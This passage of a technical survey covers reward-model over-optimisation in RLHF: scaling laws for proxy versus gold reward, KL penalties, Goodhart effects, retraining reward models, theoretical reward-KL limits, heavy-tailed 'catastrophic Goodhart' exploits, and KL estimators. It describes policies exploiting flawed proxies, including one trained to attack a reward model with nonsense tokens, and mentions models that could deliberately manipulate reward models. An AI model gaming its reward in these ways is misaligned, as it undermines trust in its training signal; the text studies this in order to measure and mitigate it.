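A close fit is weak evidence when the formula has two free coefficients and a shape chosen to suit the data. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had sampled only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, and the new measurements followed the predicted curve. The RL formula has passed a weaker test. According to the 2023 version of the paper, the researchers chose it after seeing all the data, then fitted the coefficients to the low-KL part of each curve and checked how well they predicted the rest.

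Direct preference methods such as DPO, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or RL, show a similar hump. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as KL increased, and that many runs with a loose KL constraint performed best after a quarter of a pass through the data. The RL formula fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in √KL, the form of the best-of-n curve.

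### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold reward began to fall. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For RL, a single α fitted all proxy sizes, and only β fell as the proxies grew. The peak depends exponentially on α/β, so small changes in β have large effects. In the example above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the maximum gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79.

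The proxy scores were harder to model. They eventually grew roughly linearly with √KL, as Bai and colleagues had found, but the curve bent early on, and a straight-line fit predicted them poorly. Practitioners would most like to forecast the gap between proxy and gold scores, which requires predicting both, and the formulas predict only the gold scores well.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Larger proxies improved faster past this threshold but did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to reach it. This result contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be peculiar to this set-up. The threshold could in principle reflect too few training steps, so the researchers compared repeated data with new data. Random guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons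 reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Gold reward also rose substantially with new comparisons but did not rise with repetition.

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later addressed this gap. Gao and colleagues did find weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss are about equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on.

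Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. The policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same for both, although a stronger optimiser could plausibly have found the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies were small by current standards. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

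### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

In one experiment the researchers trained a policy and a proxy, each with 1.2 billion parameters, under a range of KL penalties. The penalised runs levelled off at a lower KL than the unpenalised ones. But when the researchers plotted gold reward against KL, the curves for all the penalties coincided. A policy at a given KL had the same gold reward whether a penalty had held it there or it had reached that KL during an unpenalised run. Training without a penalty and stopping early would therefore have given the same gold reward.

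A KL penalty can determine where training stops. If proxy reward grows as a · √KL and the penalty has weight λ, training maximises a · √KL − λ · KL, which peaks at KL = a²/(4λ²). Below that KL, each extra nat adds more reward than the penalty subtracts, and above it each extra nat adds less, so the run settles there. Halving λ should multiply the final KL by four, close to the factor of five among Stiennon and colleagues' policies.

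If this result holds generally, the KL penalty protects against over-optimisation no better than early stopping does. A penalised run can settle past the peak in gold reward, with a stable KL and a high proxy reward. Choosing the penalty weight well, like choosing when to stop, requires knowing where gold reward peaks.

At the same KL, however, penalised runs had a higher proxy reward than unpenalised ones, and so a larger gap between proxy and gold. For this reason, the researchers left the penalty out of their other experiments. The difference also means that the penalised and early-stopped policies were not the same, even though their gold scores were equal. The paper's first author announced the work in a forum post, leogao's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where a reader argued that the equivalence must break down for a good enough proxy. If the proxy nearly matches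 the gold model, a policy with more proxy reward at the same KL must also have more gold reward, so the penalty would increase the gold reward at a given KL. The researchers guessed in reply that penalised runs, which need many more steps to reach a given KL, may use the extra steps to exploit the proxy further. If so, the proxy advantage would disappear with a better reward model, and the equivalence would hold. They did not run an experiment that could decide between the two explanations.

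Gao and colleagues also trusted this finding less than their others. It had recurred in other environments, but not under some other hyperparameter settings. The comparison rests on overlapping curves in one plot, and they had no data on how far the penalised and early-stopped policies were from each other. PPO's clipping further complicates the comparison because it also slows the growth of KL from the initial policy. They could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

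### Why KL does not compare methods

Within each method, gold reward followed a smooth curve against KL and peaked in a consistent place, but KL was misleading for comparing methods. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward also began to fall at a much higher KL. Comparing them at equal KL would make best-of-n look like the better optimiser at low values and PPO look like the safer one at high values, mostly because the two methods use different amounts of KL.

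Best-of-n stays close to the initial policy because it only chooses among that policy's own responses, and its KL grows with the logarithm of n. PPO builds each update on the last, and without a penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that KL is unrelated to reward, as in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation experiments. Suppose the initial policy opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training happens to make it always write "Sure". That adds 0.69 nats without changing the score from either reward model. Twenty independent habits of this kind add 14 nats, nearly twice the KL of the peak in the example with β = 0.5. Best-of-n would not change these proportions, because it changes the probability of a response only according to its score. Conversely, Gao and colleagues note that a small, targeted change could alter a policy's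 behaviour substantially while adding very little KL.

OpenAI's 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* sums this up as "not all nats are equal". It reports that RL in settings such as summarisation could typically reach about 10 nats before true performance started to fall. Best-of-n is efficient in nats but computationally demanding, since it would need around 60,000 samples per prompt to get that far.

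Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward was a better scale than KL for comparing the two methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the methods' curves looked much more alike, although PPO at first gained less gold reward for the same proxy reward and later reached a higher peak. The same plot would work for comparing runs with different reward models only if the models' scores were first normalised, as the researchers did here.

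### Noise and extrapolation

In their 2022 paper, Gao and colleagues used Goodhart's law to explain the shape of the curves. This adage from economics says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had earlier divided the ways this happens into four kinds, and Gao and colleagues used two of them to interpret α and β.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold reward X plus independent noise Z. Responses picked for a high proxy score will tend to have a high X, but also lucky noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, a response with proxy score c has an expected gold reward of

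c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If gold reward has a variance of 1, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.8 points of gold reward when the noise variance is 0.25, and 0.5 points when it is 1. In both cases gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but never declines, however strong the selection. Noise of this kind can therefore explain the slower rise, and Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the slope of the proxy score and α as a measure of this noise. The fall in gold reward after its peak needs another explanation, or noise that violates the assumptions.

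They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, the failure of a rule outside the range where it was learned. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may learn to reward length itself. This does no harm among ordinary answers, but optimisation pushes the policy towards lengths absent from the comparisons, where more text makes an answer worse. Under this interpretation, β measures how badly the proxy extrapolates, and because β declines smoothly as the proxy gets larger, larger reward models are more robust.

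The evidence for this split is thin, because the experiments did not vary noise and extrapolation separately. For RL, the boundary between the two effects also depends on the unit of KL. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats rescales d, and the logarithm then moves part of β into α. One reader of the forum post doubted that Goodhart effects separate so neatly, and the reply conceded that everything except well-behaved noise is "a bit blurry". The 2023 version keeps the argument about noise but drops the passage that attributed β to extrapolation.

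### Retraining the reward model

Retraining the reward model on fresh labels had helped Ziegler and colleagues with summaries, and the RL formula gives an estimate of how much it should help in general. Divide a total distance d into k rounds of length d/k and retrain the proxy before each one. Assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The total reward is then k times the reward of one short round:

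k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd · log k

Retraining therefore adds βd · log k to the reward. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = e, a single round gives a reward of 1.36, and the second, third and fourth rounds add 0.94, 0.55 and 0.39. The α term does not change, so retraining should not reduce the effect of ordinary noise. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short, but did not test this.

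Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of retraining in AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, the policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, they added comparisons on 1,000 instructions and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a KL penalty of only 0.0001. They used eight random seeds for all but one configuration, which had four.

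In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and ended below its starting level. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold reward even at high KL. Training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results, with the clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration. Average scores understated the remaining over-optimisation. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that they diverged again at high KL in every round.

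The diminishing returns resemble the log k in the formula, but the experiment did not test the formula cleanly. The proxies in the best configuration had four times as much data in the last round as in the first, so the coefficients would have changed even without any new kind of response. More data cannot fully explain why the collapse was prevented, since proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented it. The best configuration also restarted the policy from the supervised model in every round, whereas the formula assumes each round continues from where the last one ended.

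Starting each round from the previous round's final policy worked worst. Those runs over-optimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then the policy had lost much of its entropy, leaving little variety for RL to select from. This does not refute Gao and colleagues' formula either, because the formula assumes short rounds and these ran well past their peaks. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy gave steady improvement on average, particularly with the larger proxy, but the seeds that had over-optimised most did not recover.

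## How far PPO and GRPO fall short of the best possible reward for a given KL

Gao and colleagues measured the reward that PPO and best-of-n obtained at each KL from the reference, but not the maximum any method could have obtained. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, Apple, 2026) works out that maximum and compares PPO, best-of-n and GRPO with it.

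### The gain of the ideal policy

The highest average reward reachable at each KL is called the reward–KL frontier. The policies on it are the exact solutions of the KL-penalised objective that Lambert derived, written here with λ for the penalty weight:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

This reweighting is known as exponential tilting. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by 2.7 at λ = 1 and by 7.4 at λ = 0.5. No policy with the same KL can have a higher average reward, because it would then score higher than π* on the objective that π* maximises. Lowering λ from a large value towards zero traces out the whole frontier.

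To find the gain in reward, take the logarithm of the formula and rearrange it:

r = λ · log(π*/π_ref) + λ · log Z

Averaged over responses from π*, the right-hand side is λ · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + λ · log Z. Averaged over responses from the reference model, it is −λ · KL(π_ref ‖ π*) + λ · log Z. Subtracting the second average from the first removes log Z and leaves

gain = λ · [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)]

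The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. Its first term is the usual KL from the reference. The second term averages over the reference model's responses, so it becomes large when the tilted policy almost never produces responses that the reference model often produces.

This formula is exact but requires π*, which nobody has. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance over responses from the reference model:

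gain = Cov_ref(r, exp(r/λ)/Z)

Estimating the best possible gain in reward takes no training. We sample responses from the reference model, score them, weight each by exp(r/λ), and subtract the plain average score from the weighted average. The same scores give the KL, which is the weighted average divided by λ, minus log Z, where Z is the average weight. If four responses score 0, 0, 1 and 2, and λ = 1, the weights are 1, 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The weighted average score is then 1.45 and the plain average is 0.75, a gain of 0.70. Z is 3.03 and log Z is 1.11, so the KL is 1.45 − 1.11 = 0.34 nats.

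Real estimates need many more samples, especially for small λ, where a few top-scoring responses have nearly all the weight. The researchers found that about 1,000 responses per prompt were enough for most of the frontier, and used 10,000. A KL estimate from n responses cannot exceed log n, which it reaches when one response has all the weight. For 10,000 responses, the limit is 9.2 nats.

### Where the square-root law holds

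The square-root law of Bai and colleagues holds exactly when rewards under the reference model follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance σ², because multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(r/λ) shifts it upwards by σ²/λ without changing its width. Therefore

gain = σ²/λ

KL = σ²/(2λ²)

and eliminating λ gives gain = σ · √(2 · KL). For σ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the gain and the KL are both 2. The KL in the opposite direction is also 2, so the Jeffreys divergence is 4, and multiplying it by λ gives the gain of 2 again. Halving λ to 0.25 doubles the gain to 4 and quadruples the KL to 8.

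Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that σ · √(2 · KL) is an upper bound on the gain in average reward whenever the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference model (roughly, its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance σ²). The bound depends only on how rewards are distributed before training, so no algorithm can beat it. If the rewards are Gaussian, the best policy attains it exactly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that their result disproves √KL scaling and that no policy attains the square-root bound.

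The law holds for almost any reward when the tilting is very light, meaning λ is large. In that case exp(r/λ) is close to 1 + r/λ, so the covariance is close to Var(r)/λ. The variance of reward under the reference model therefore determines how steeply the frontier rises at first.

At larger KL, the shape of the reward distribution also matters. If the reward is pass-or-fail and the reference model passes a prompt half the time, σ is 0.5. Passing every time then gains 0.5 and requires a KL of log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, at which the square-root formula predicts a gain of 0.59. If the reference model passes only 10 per cent of the time, σ is 0.3. Passing every time then gains 0.9 and requires log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, at which the formula predicts only 0.64. (Mroueh's bound still holds, because this lopsided distribution is sub-Gaussian only for a σ larger than its standard deviation.) In both cases the frontier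 is flat beyond that point because there is no more reward to gain. A curve that bends away from √KL may therefore reflect the reward's distribution rather than a change in how training works.

### Best-of-n, PPO and GRPO against the limit

Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran two experiments, one on safety and one on summarisation. The safety experiment used BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The starting policy was Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, and the reward model was also built from Zephyr. The summarisation experiment used Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and the policy and reward model were both one-billion-parameter Pythia models. They estimated each frontier with λ between 0.01 and 10, and ran best-of-n with n up to 10,000. They estimated the KL of best-of-n with a method from Beirami and colleagues, which corrects for repeated samples by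 taking into account the chosen response's probability under the reference model.

The highest gains within the range of KL covered by each estimated frontier were:

| | BeaverTails (up to 9.14 nats) | TL;DR (up to 7.96 nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 (98%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| Best GRPO run | 2.117 (77%) | 0.282 (73%) |
| Best PPO run | 2.084 (75%) | 0.214 (55%) |

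These are maxima over a range, so the methods may have reached them at different KLs. The plotted curves compare the methods at equal KL, and they also show PPO and GRPO well below the frontier throughout, while best-of-n stays close to it. The researchers left the two highest-scoring PPO runs on TL;DR out of their main figure because their curves were too noisy. The next-best run gained 0.187, or 48 per cent of the limit.

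Best-of-n should come close to the limit if rewards are Gaussian. The best of 10 samples is then on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, at a KL of 1.40 nats, and the maximum possible at that KL is 1.67. The best of 1,000 samples averages 3.24, and the maximum at its KL is 3.44. In both cases, best-of-n obtains more than 90 per cent of the possible gain.

At the far end of the plot, best-of-n and the estimated limit agree partly by construction. As λ approaches zero, the estimated limit approaches the highest reward among the 10,000 sampled responses, which is also what best-of-10,000 selects. The true limit may be higher there, in which case the table understates how far PPO and GRPO fall short. For Gaussian rewards, the limit at 9.14 nats would be 4.28 standard deviations above the mean, but the best of 10,000 samples averages only 3.85.

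The settings also made a large difference, particularly for PPO. Each run's highest gain ranged from 0.918 to 2.084 across 13 PPO runs on BeaverTails, and from 0.011 to 0.214 across 15 on TL;DR. GRPO varied less, from 1.886 to 2.117 on BeaverTails and from 0.175 to 0.282 on TL;DR. But two GRPO runs on BeaverTails with identical listed settings reached 2.104 and 1.909. That difference of 0.195 is almost a third of the best run's distance from the limit, and far larger than the 0.033 between the best GRPO run and the best PPO run. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that GRPO beats PPO on BeaverTails, though it is good evidence that both methods fall short of the frontier.

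### Whether a gap means a worse algorithm

Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that current RL methods have a structural limitation. Beirami and colleagues list several earlier studies in which best-of-n also matched or beat KL-penalised RL on plots of reward against KL. But a policy can fall below the frontier for reasons that matter little to a user.

One reason PPO and GRPO fall short is that some of the changes RL makes to the policy increase KL without affecting reward, as in Gao and colleagues' comparison. Where the square-root law holds, a policy with 75 per cent of the gain possible at its KL could have obtained the same reward with 0.75² ≈ 56 per cent of that KL, so the other 44 per cent added no reward. Finding out whether the extra KL did any harm would require testing the model's other abilities, because KL is only a proxy for them.

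Each PPO or GRPO point is also a checkpoint from a training run, not the optimal policy for its λ. In the PPO runs on BeaverTails, the penalty weight was between 0.001 and 0.05. With Gaussian rewards and σ = 1, even a weight of 0.05 would put the optimal policy at 200 nats, far beyond the plotted range. Checkpoints below 9 nats therefore mostly show the path the optimiser took, which depends on learning rate, batch size and gradient noise. The network also has to change its outputs through one set of weights shared by all prompts, whereas the formula tilts the distribution for each prompt separately.

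Best-of-n also takes far more compute to run, since best-of-10,000 generates and scores 10,000 responses to every prompt, while a trained policy generates one. Beirami and colleagues report that choosing the best continuation block by block generally reaches similar trade-offs with a tenth as many samples, and other researchers have trained models to imitate best-of-n's choices. Without such changes, best-of-n is more useful as a benchmark for RL than as a replacement for it.

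There is, however, evidence that part of PPO's gap comes from the algorithm. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the KL penalty and PPO's clipping conflict more as the policy moves away from its starting point. Fewer policies are then close to both the starting model and the version that produced the rollouts, and the two restrictions together exclude some good ones.

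They replaced the single KL penalty with two, one for diverging from the starting model π₀ and one for diverging from the recent policy π_t. This is equivalent to a single penalty for diverging from a blend of the two, proportional to π₀^a · π_t^(1−a), where a sets the balance, so the reference changes with the policy during training. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the modified PPO earned more reward than standard PPO at the same KL, and the gap widened as KL grew. Average reward was 9.07 for standard PPO, 9.52 for the modified version without clipping and 9.58 with clipping. A larger language model judged the outputs and preferred the two variants to standard PPO 59 and 60 per cent of the time.

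Changing the update rule cannot change the best possible reward for a given KL, so standard PPO must have fallen short of it. However, He et al. did not estimate this limit, so their result does not show how much of the gap the change closed.

### When the reward is a proxy

The frontier applies to whichever reward the policy is trained on. If the reward model is flawed, a policy on the frontier has only exploited it as efficiently as its KL allows. Monteiro Paes and colleagues scored every method with the reward model used for training, so their plots do not show which method produced better answers.

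Their covariance formula can also predict gold reward. If training tilts the reference model by a proxy r̃, the gain in gold reward r* is

gold gain = Cov_ref(r*, exp(r̃/λ)/Z̃)

where Z̃ is the average of exp(r̃/λ). From this, the researchers derive the loss caused by using the proxy instead of the gold reward at the same λ. The loss contains the term exp(error/λ), and they conclude that reward hacking worsens exponentially as the penalty weakens.

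Only some errors in the proxy reward reduce the gold reward gained at a given λ. If the error is independent of the gold reward, and exp(error/λ) has a finite average, training on the proxy gains exactly as much gold reward as training on the gold reward at the same λ, but the KL is higher. For example, suppose the gold reward and the error are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and λ = 0.5. Both kinds of training gain 2 points of gold reward, but the KL is 4 nats with the proxy instead of 2, and the proxy reward rises by 4. As in Gao and colleagues' analysis of noise, gold reward falls only with another kind of error, such as one related to quality.

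Ordinary preference training can leave such errors in place. If labellers compare refusals only with other refusals, and helpful answers only with other helpful answers, the reward model learns the order within each group but not how the groups compare. Adding 10 points to every refusal would leave its training loss unchanged, yet the tilted policy would refuse far more often. Averaging several reward models reduces errors that differ between them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks with the square root of the number of models, provided the models are right on average, which they are not if they all share a bias.

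### How much reward the preference data can support

A reward model trained on few comparisons can improve the policy only by a limited amount, whatever the policy's KL. Aouad and colleagues studied how the achievable gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, M, and the KL budget, K.

Their theory describes a simplified world. Each possible response has its own gold reward, drawn independently from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of all responses suitable as answers. The policy sees the results of M pairwise comparisons and then picks a response. Its average gain over the reference model satisfies

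gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The term with K is the square-root bound again, and the term with M comes from counting the responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so picking one yields only average reward in expectation. At best, the policy can pick the highest-reward response among those the data cover, and the largest of N Gaussian draws exceeds their mean by no more than σ · √(2 log N) on average.

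The paper also shows that a policy can come close to this bound, for example by choosing about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair to get a complete ranking. For large budgets, the gain is then within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. The same rate holds with noisy labels, although it may take more comparisons to appear.

Returns on data diminish sharply. If p is 1 per cent, 600 comparisons support a gain of at most 2.3σ and 300,000 support at most 4.2σ, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the maximum gain. The KL budget beyond which the bound stops rising increases from 2.6 to 8.7 nats. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in proportion to log(pM). This gives a rate of increase but not a specific budget, because p is a feature of the model that nobody has measured for real prompts.

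The bound explains why gold reward stops rising but not why it falls. The proxy used in the construction is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the comparisons. Average gold reward always equals average proxy reward for such a proxy, so over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' sense cannot occur. The fall seen in experiments must come from reward models that use their data less well or extrapolate badly.

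To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. They had it label 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

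For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M, 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. The data clearly rule out fast growth, but they hardly separate √(log M) from log M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) plotted against log M departs from a straight line by only about 4 per cent of its total rise. Statistical tests did not distinguish the two for the smallest proxy in any setting, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the tests favoured √(log M).

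Taking the peak favours the proxies, because knowing when to stop requires the gold reward in practice. Every prompt contributed the same number of pairs, so larger datasets also had more prompts, and the results do not separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

The researchers tested best-of-n and exponential tilting without training any policies. They applied tilting by reweighting the 8,192 sampled responses, and the two methods gave similar fits. PPO and GRPO gain less reward for the same KL than either method, so a KL budget that suits best-of-n may be too small for them.

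### Rare, extreme errors

The bounds so far assume that very high scores are extremely rare under the reference model. This assumption fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding a score t under that model falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). The average of exp(r/λ) is then infinite for every λ, so the tilted optimum does not exist. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, for any target average reward and any positive limit on KL from the reference, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

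The construction moves a tiny amount of probability onto extreme scores. Suppose the chance that a response from the reference model scores above t is exp(−√t). Scores above one million then have a probability of e^(−1000). Now take a policy that writes such a response once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average reward is about 10 points higher, but its KL is only

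0.00001 · log(0.00001 / e^(−1000)) ≈ 0.01 nats

If the policy produces a score above 100 million once in ten million responses, the gain is still about 10 points and the KL falls to 0.001 nats. With Gaussian rewards, by contrast, more extreme scores give less reward per nat of KL, because each response scoring t standard deviations above the mean contributes about t²/2 nats to the average.

If the extreme scores are errors of the reward model, the average proxy reward rises sharply while nearly every response stays as good or bad as before, and the KL divergence does not reveal the problem. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty lets gold reward grow without limit if quality has no upper bound. However, they add that independence does not seem to hold in practice.

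The theorem proves that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that, under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and KL are more likely to both grow large. They are more worried about methods that hold KL at a fixed target, like the controller of Ziegler and colleagues. At a fixed KL, making rare exploits more extreme raises average reward while using little KL, and letting ordinary answers slip back to the reference model's quality frees KL for those exploits.

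Existing reward models did not appear to have the problem. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from a seven-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly Gaussian. For random strings of tokens, the scores were roughly Gaussian under a smaller reward model but ambiguous under Starling. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1 per cent of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise average reward by less than 0.03. These tests cover only two reward models, and the search may have missed a better exploit.

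Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with the Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on large probability ratios:

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_π[(π/π_ref)^(α−1)]

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes KL. At α = 2, the policy that exploits scores above one million has a divergence of about 977 nats, compared with a KL of 0.01, because it has made certain responses vastly more probable than before. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in reward, even for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. Best-of-n has a similar safeguard, since it can make a response at most n times as probable.

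They tested the idea with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each proxy score to a power of up to 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses, but at a power of 10 it turns a score of 2 into 1,024. A larger reward model supplied the gold scores. With a KL penalty, gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. However, all the runs used the same penalty weight, and the Rényi divergence for α above 1 is always at least as large as KL. The Rényi runs therefore differed in the strength of the penalty as well as its type, and a KL penalty with a larger weight might have prevented some of the collapse.

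In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues did not add heavy tails by hand, but trained a policy to attack a reward model directly with sequences of tokens, many of which make no sense as text. Under a KL penalty, the scores had a heavier upper tail than under a Rényi penalty, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. A reward model whose scores have light tails on a reference model's ordinary responses, which is mostly what Kwa and colleagues measured, can therefore still have heavy-tailed scores once a policy has learned where it fails.

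## How KL is estimated and how the choice can destabilise training

The exact KL divergence between a policy and its reference model is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2000 possible responses of 400 tokens, too many for any computer to sum over. Training code instead estimates KL from the few responses it samples for each prompt. It logs this estimate and, in runs with a KL penalty, also uses it in the gradient that updates the policy. An estimator that works well for logging can be useless for the gradient, and some combinations of estimator and use have made runs collapse.

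### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three formulas that training code now commonly uses. Each takes one response (or one token) sampled from the policy and needs only the ratio r = π_ref/π, the reference model's probability for that sample divided by the policy's:

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ · (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The code then averages the estimates over many samples. k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL, so its average is correct, but individual values vary widely and are often negative, although KL never is. k2 is never negative and usually varies less, but its average is not exactly the KL. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Over the policy's own samples r averages 1, so the added term cancels much of the noise without changing the average. Any multiple of r − 1 would also leave the average unchanged. The multiple that cancels the most noise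 is hard to calculate, so Schulman chose 1, which keeps k3 from being negative because log r never exceeds r − 1.

For example, suppose a model can give only two answers, A and B. The policy gives each answer half the time, while the reference model gives A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent. The true KL is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.511 nats.

| | If the sample is A | If the sample is B | Average |
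|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.588 | 1.609 | 0.511 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.734 |
| k3 | 0.212 | 0.809 | 0.511 |

k1 and k3 are right on average, and k2 is 44 per cent too high. The standard deviation is 1.10 for k1 and only 0.30 for k3.

Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the KL, while that of k2 and k3 was 1.42 times the KL. The bias of k2 was only 0.2 per cent. When the true KL was 0.5, k2 overestimated it by 25 per cent on average, and the standard deviation of k3 was 1.7 times the KL, only slightly lower than 2 times for k1. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2, but the note is about measuring KL and does not discuss what happens when training code differentiates the estimate.

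Even when used only to measure KL, k3 can fail if the policy is much narrower than the reference model. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compared a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 to one with a standard deviation of 1, using 10,000 samples from the narrower one. The true KL was 1.134. In four repetitions, k1 gave estimates between 1.126 and 1.135, while k3, which in theory has infinite variance here, gave estimates between 0.66 and 0.98.

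The same thing can happen with tokens. Suppose the reference model gives some token a 10 per cent chance and the policy has reduced this to one in a million. For that token r is 100,000, which contributes 0.1 to the average of r. If a batch never samples the token, the k3 estimate at that position will be about 0.1 nats too low. If the token does turn up, it adds a value of nearly 100,000 to the estimate. RL tends to narrow the policy, so a k3 curve can understate drift late in training and then show a huge spike caused by a single token.

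Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, use Rao–Blackwellisation, another way to reduce the noise. At each position in a sampled response, they calculate the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions instead of using only the sampled token. This requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, which takes more memory.

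### Why a correct estimate can give a wrong gradient

The KL penalty is the average of k over the policy's own responses. Changing the model's weights changes how often the policy writes each response, and it also changes the value of k for a given response. The product rule gives one term for each effect:

∇E[k] = E[k · ∇ log π] + E[∇k]

In this section, the sampling term is E[k · ∇ log π] and the value term is E[∇k]. Training code often computes only one of them, and which one depends on where the code puts the KL estimate.

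If the code subtracts β · k from the reward, as PPO for language models usually does, the policy-gradient formula multiplies k by ∇ log π and treats k as a constant. This produces the sampling term and omits the value term. If the code adds β · k to the loss, as GRPO does, automatic differentiation produces the value term but omits the sampling term, because it treats the sampled responses as fixed data.

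With k1, the value term is always zero on fresh samples. The reference model does not change, so ∇k1 = ∇ log π, and

E[∇ log π] = Σ π · ∇ log π = Σ ∇π = ∇(Σ π) = ∇1 = 0

The sampling term is therefore the whole gradient. Putting k1 in the reward gives the correct KL gradient on average. If k1 is put in the loss instead, the reference model does not appear in the resulting gradient, which adds noise but no penalty.

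The table shows how the other estimators behave in the two-answer example, giving the average gradient of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of answer A. A negative gradient means that reducing the penalty makes A more likely, which moves the policy towards the reference model. The true KL gradient is −0.549.

| | In the reward | In the loss | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
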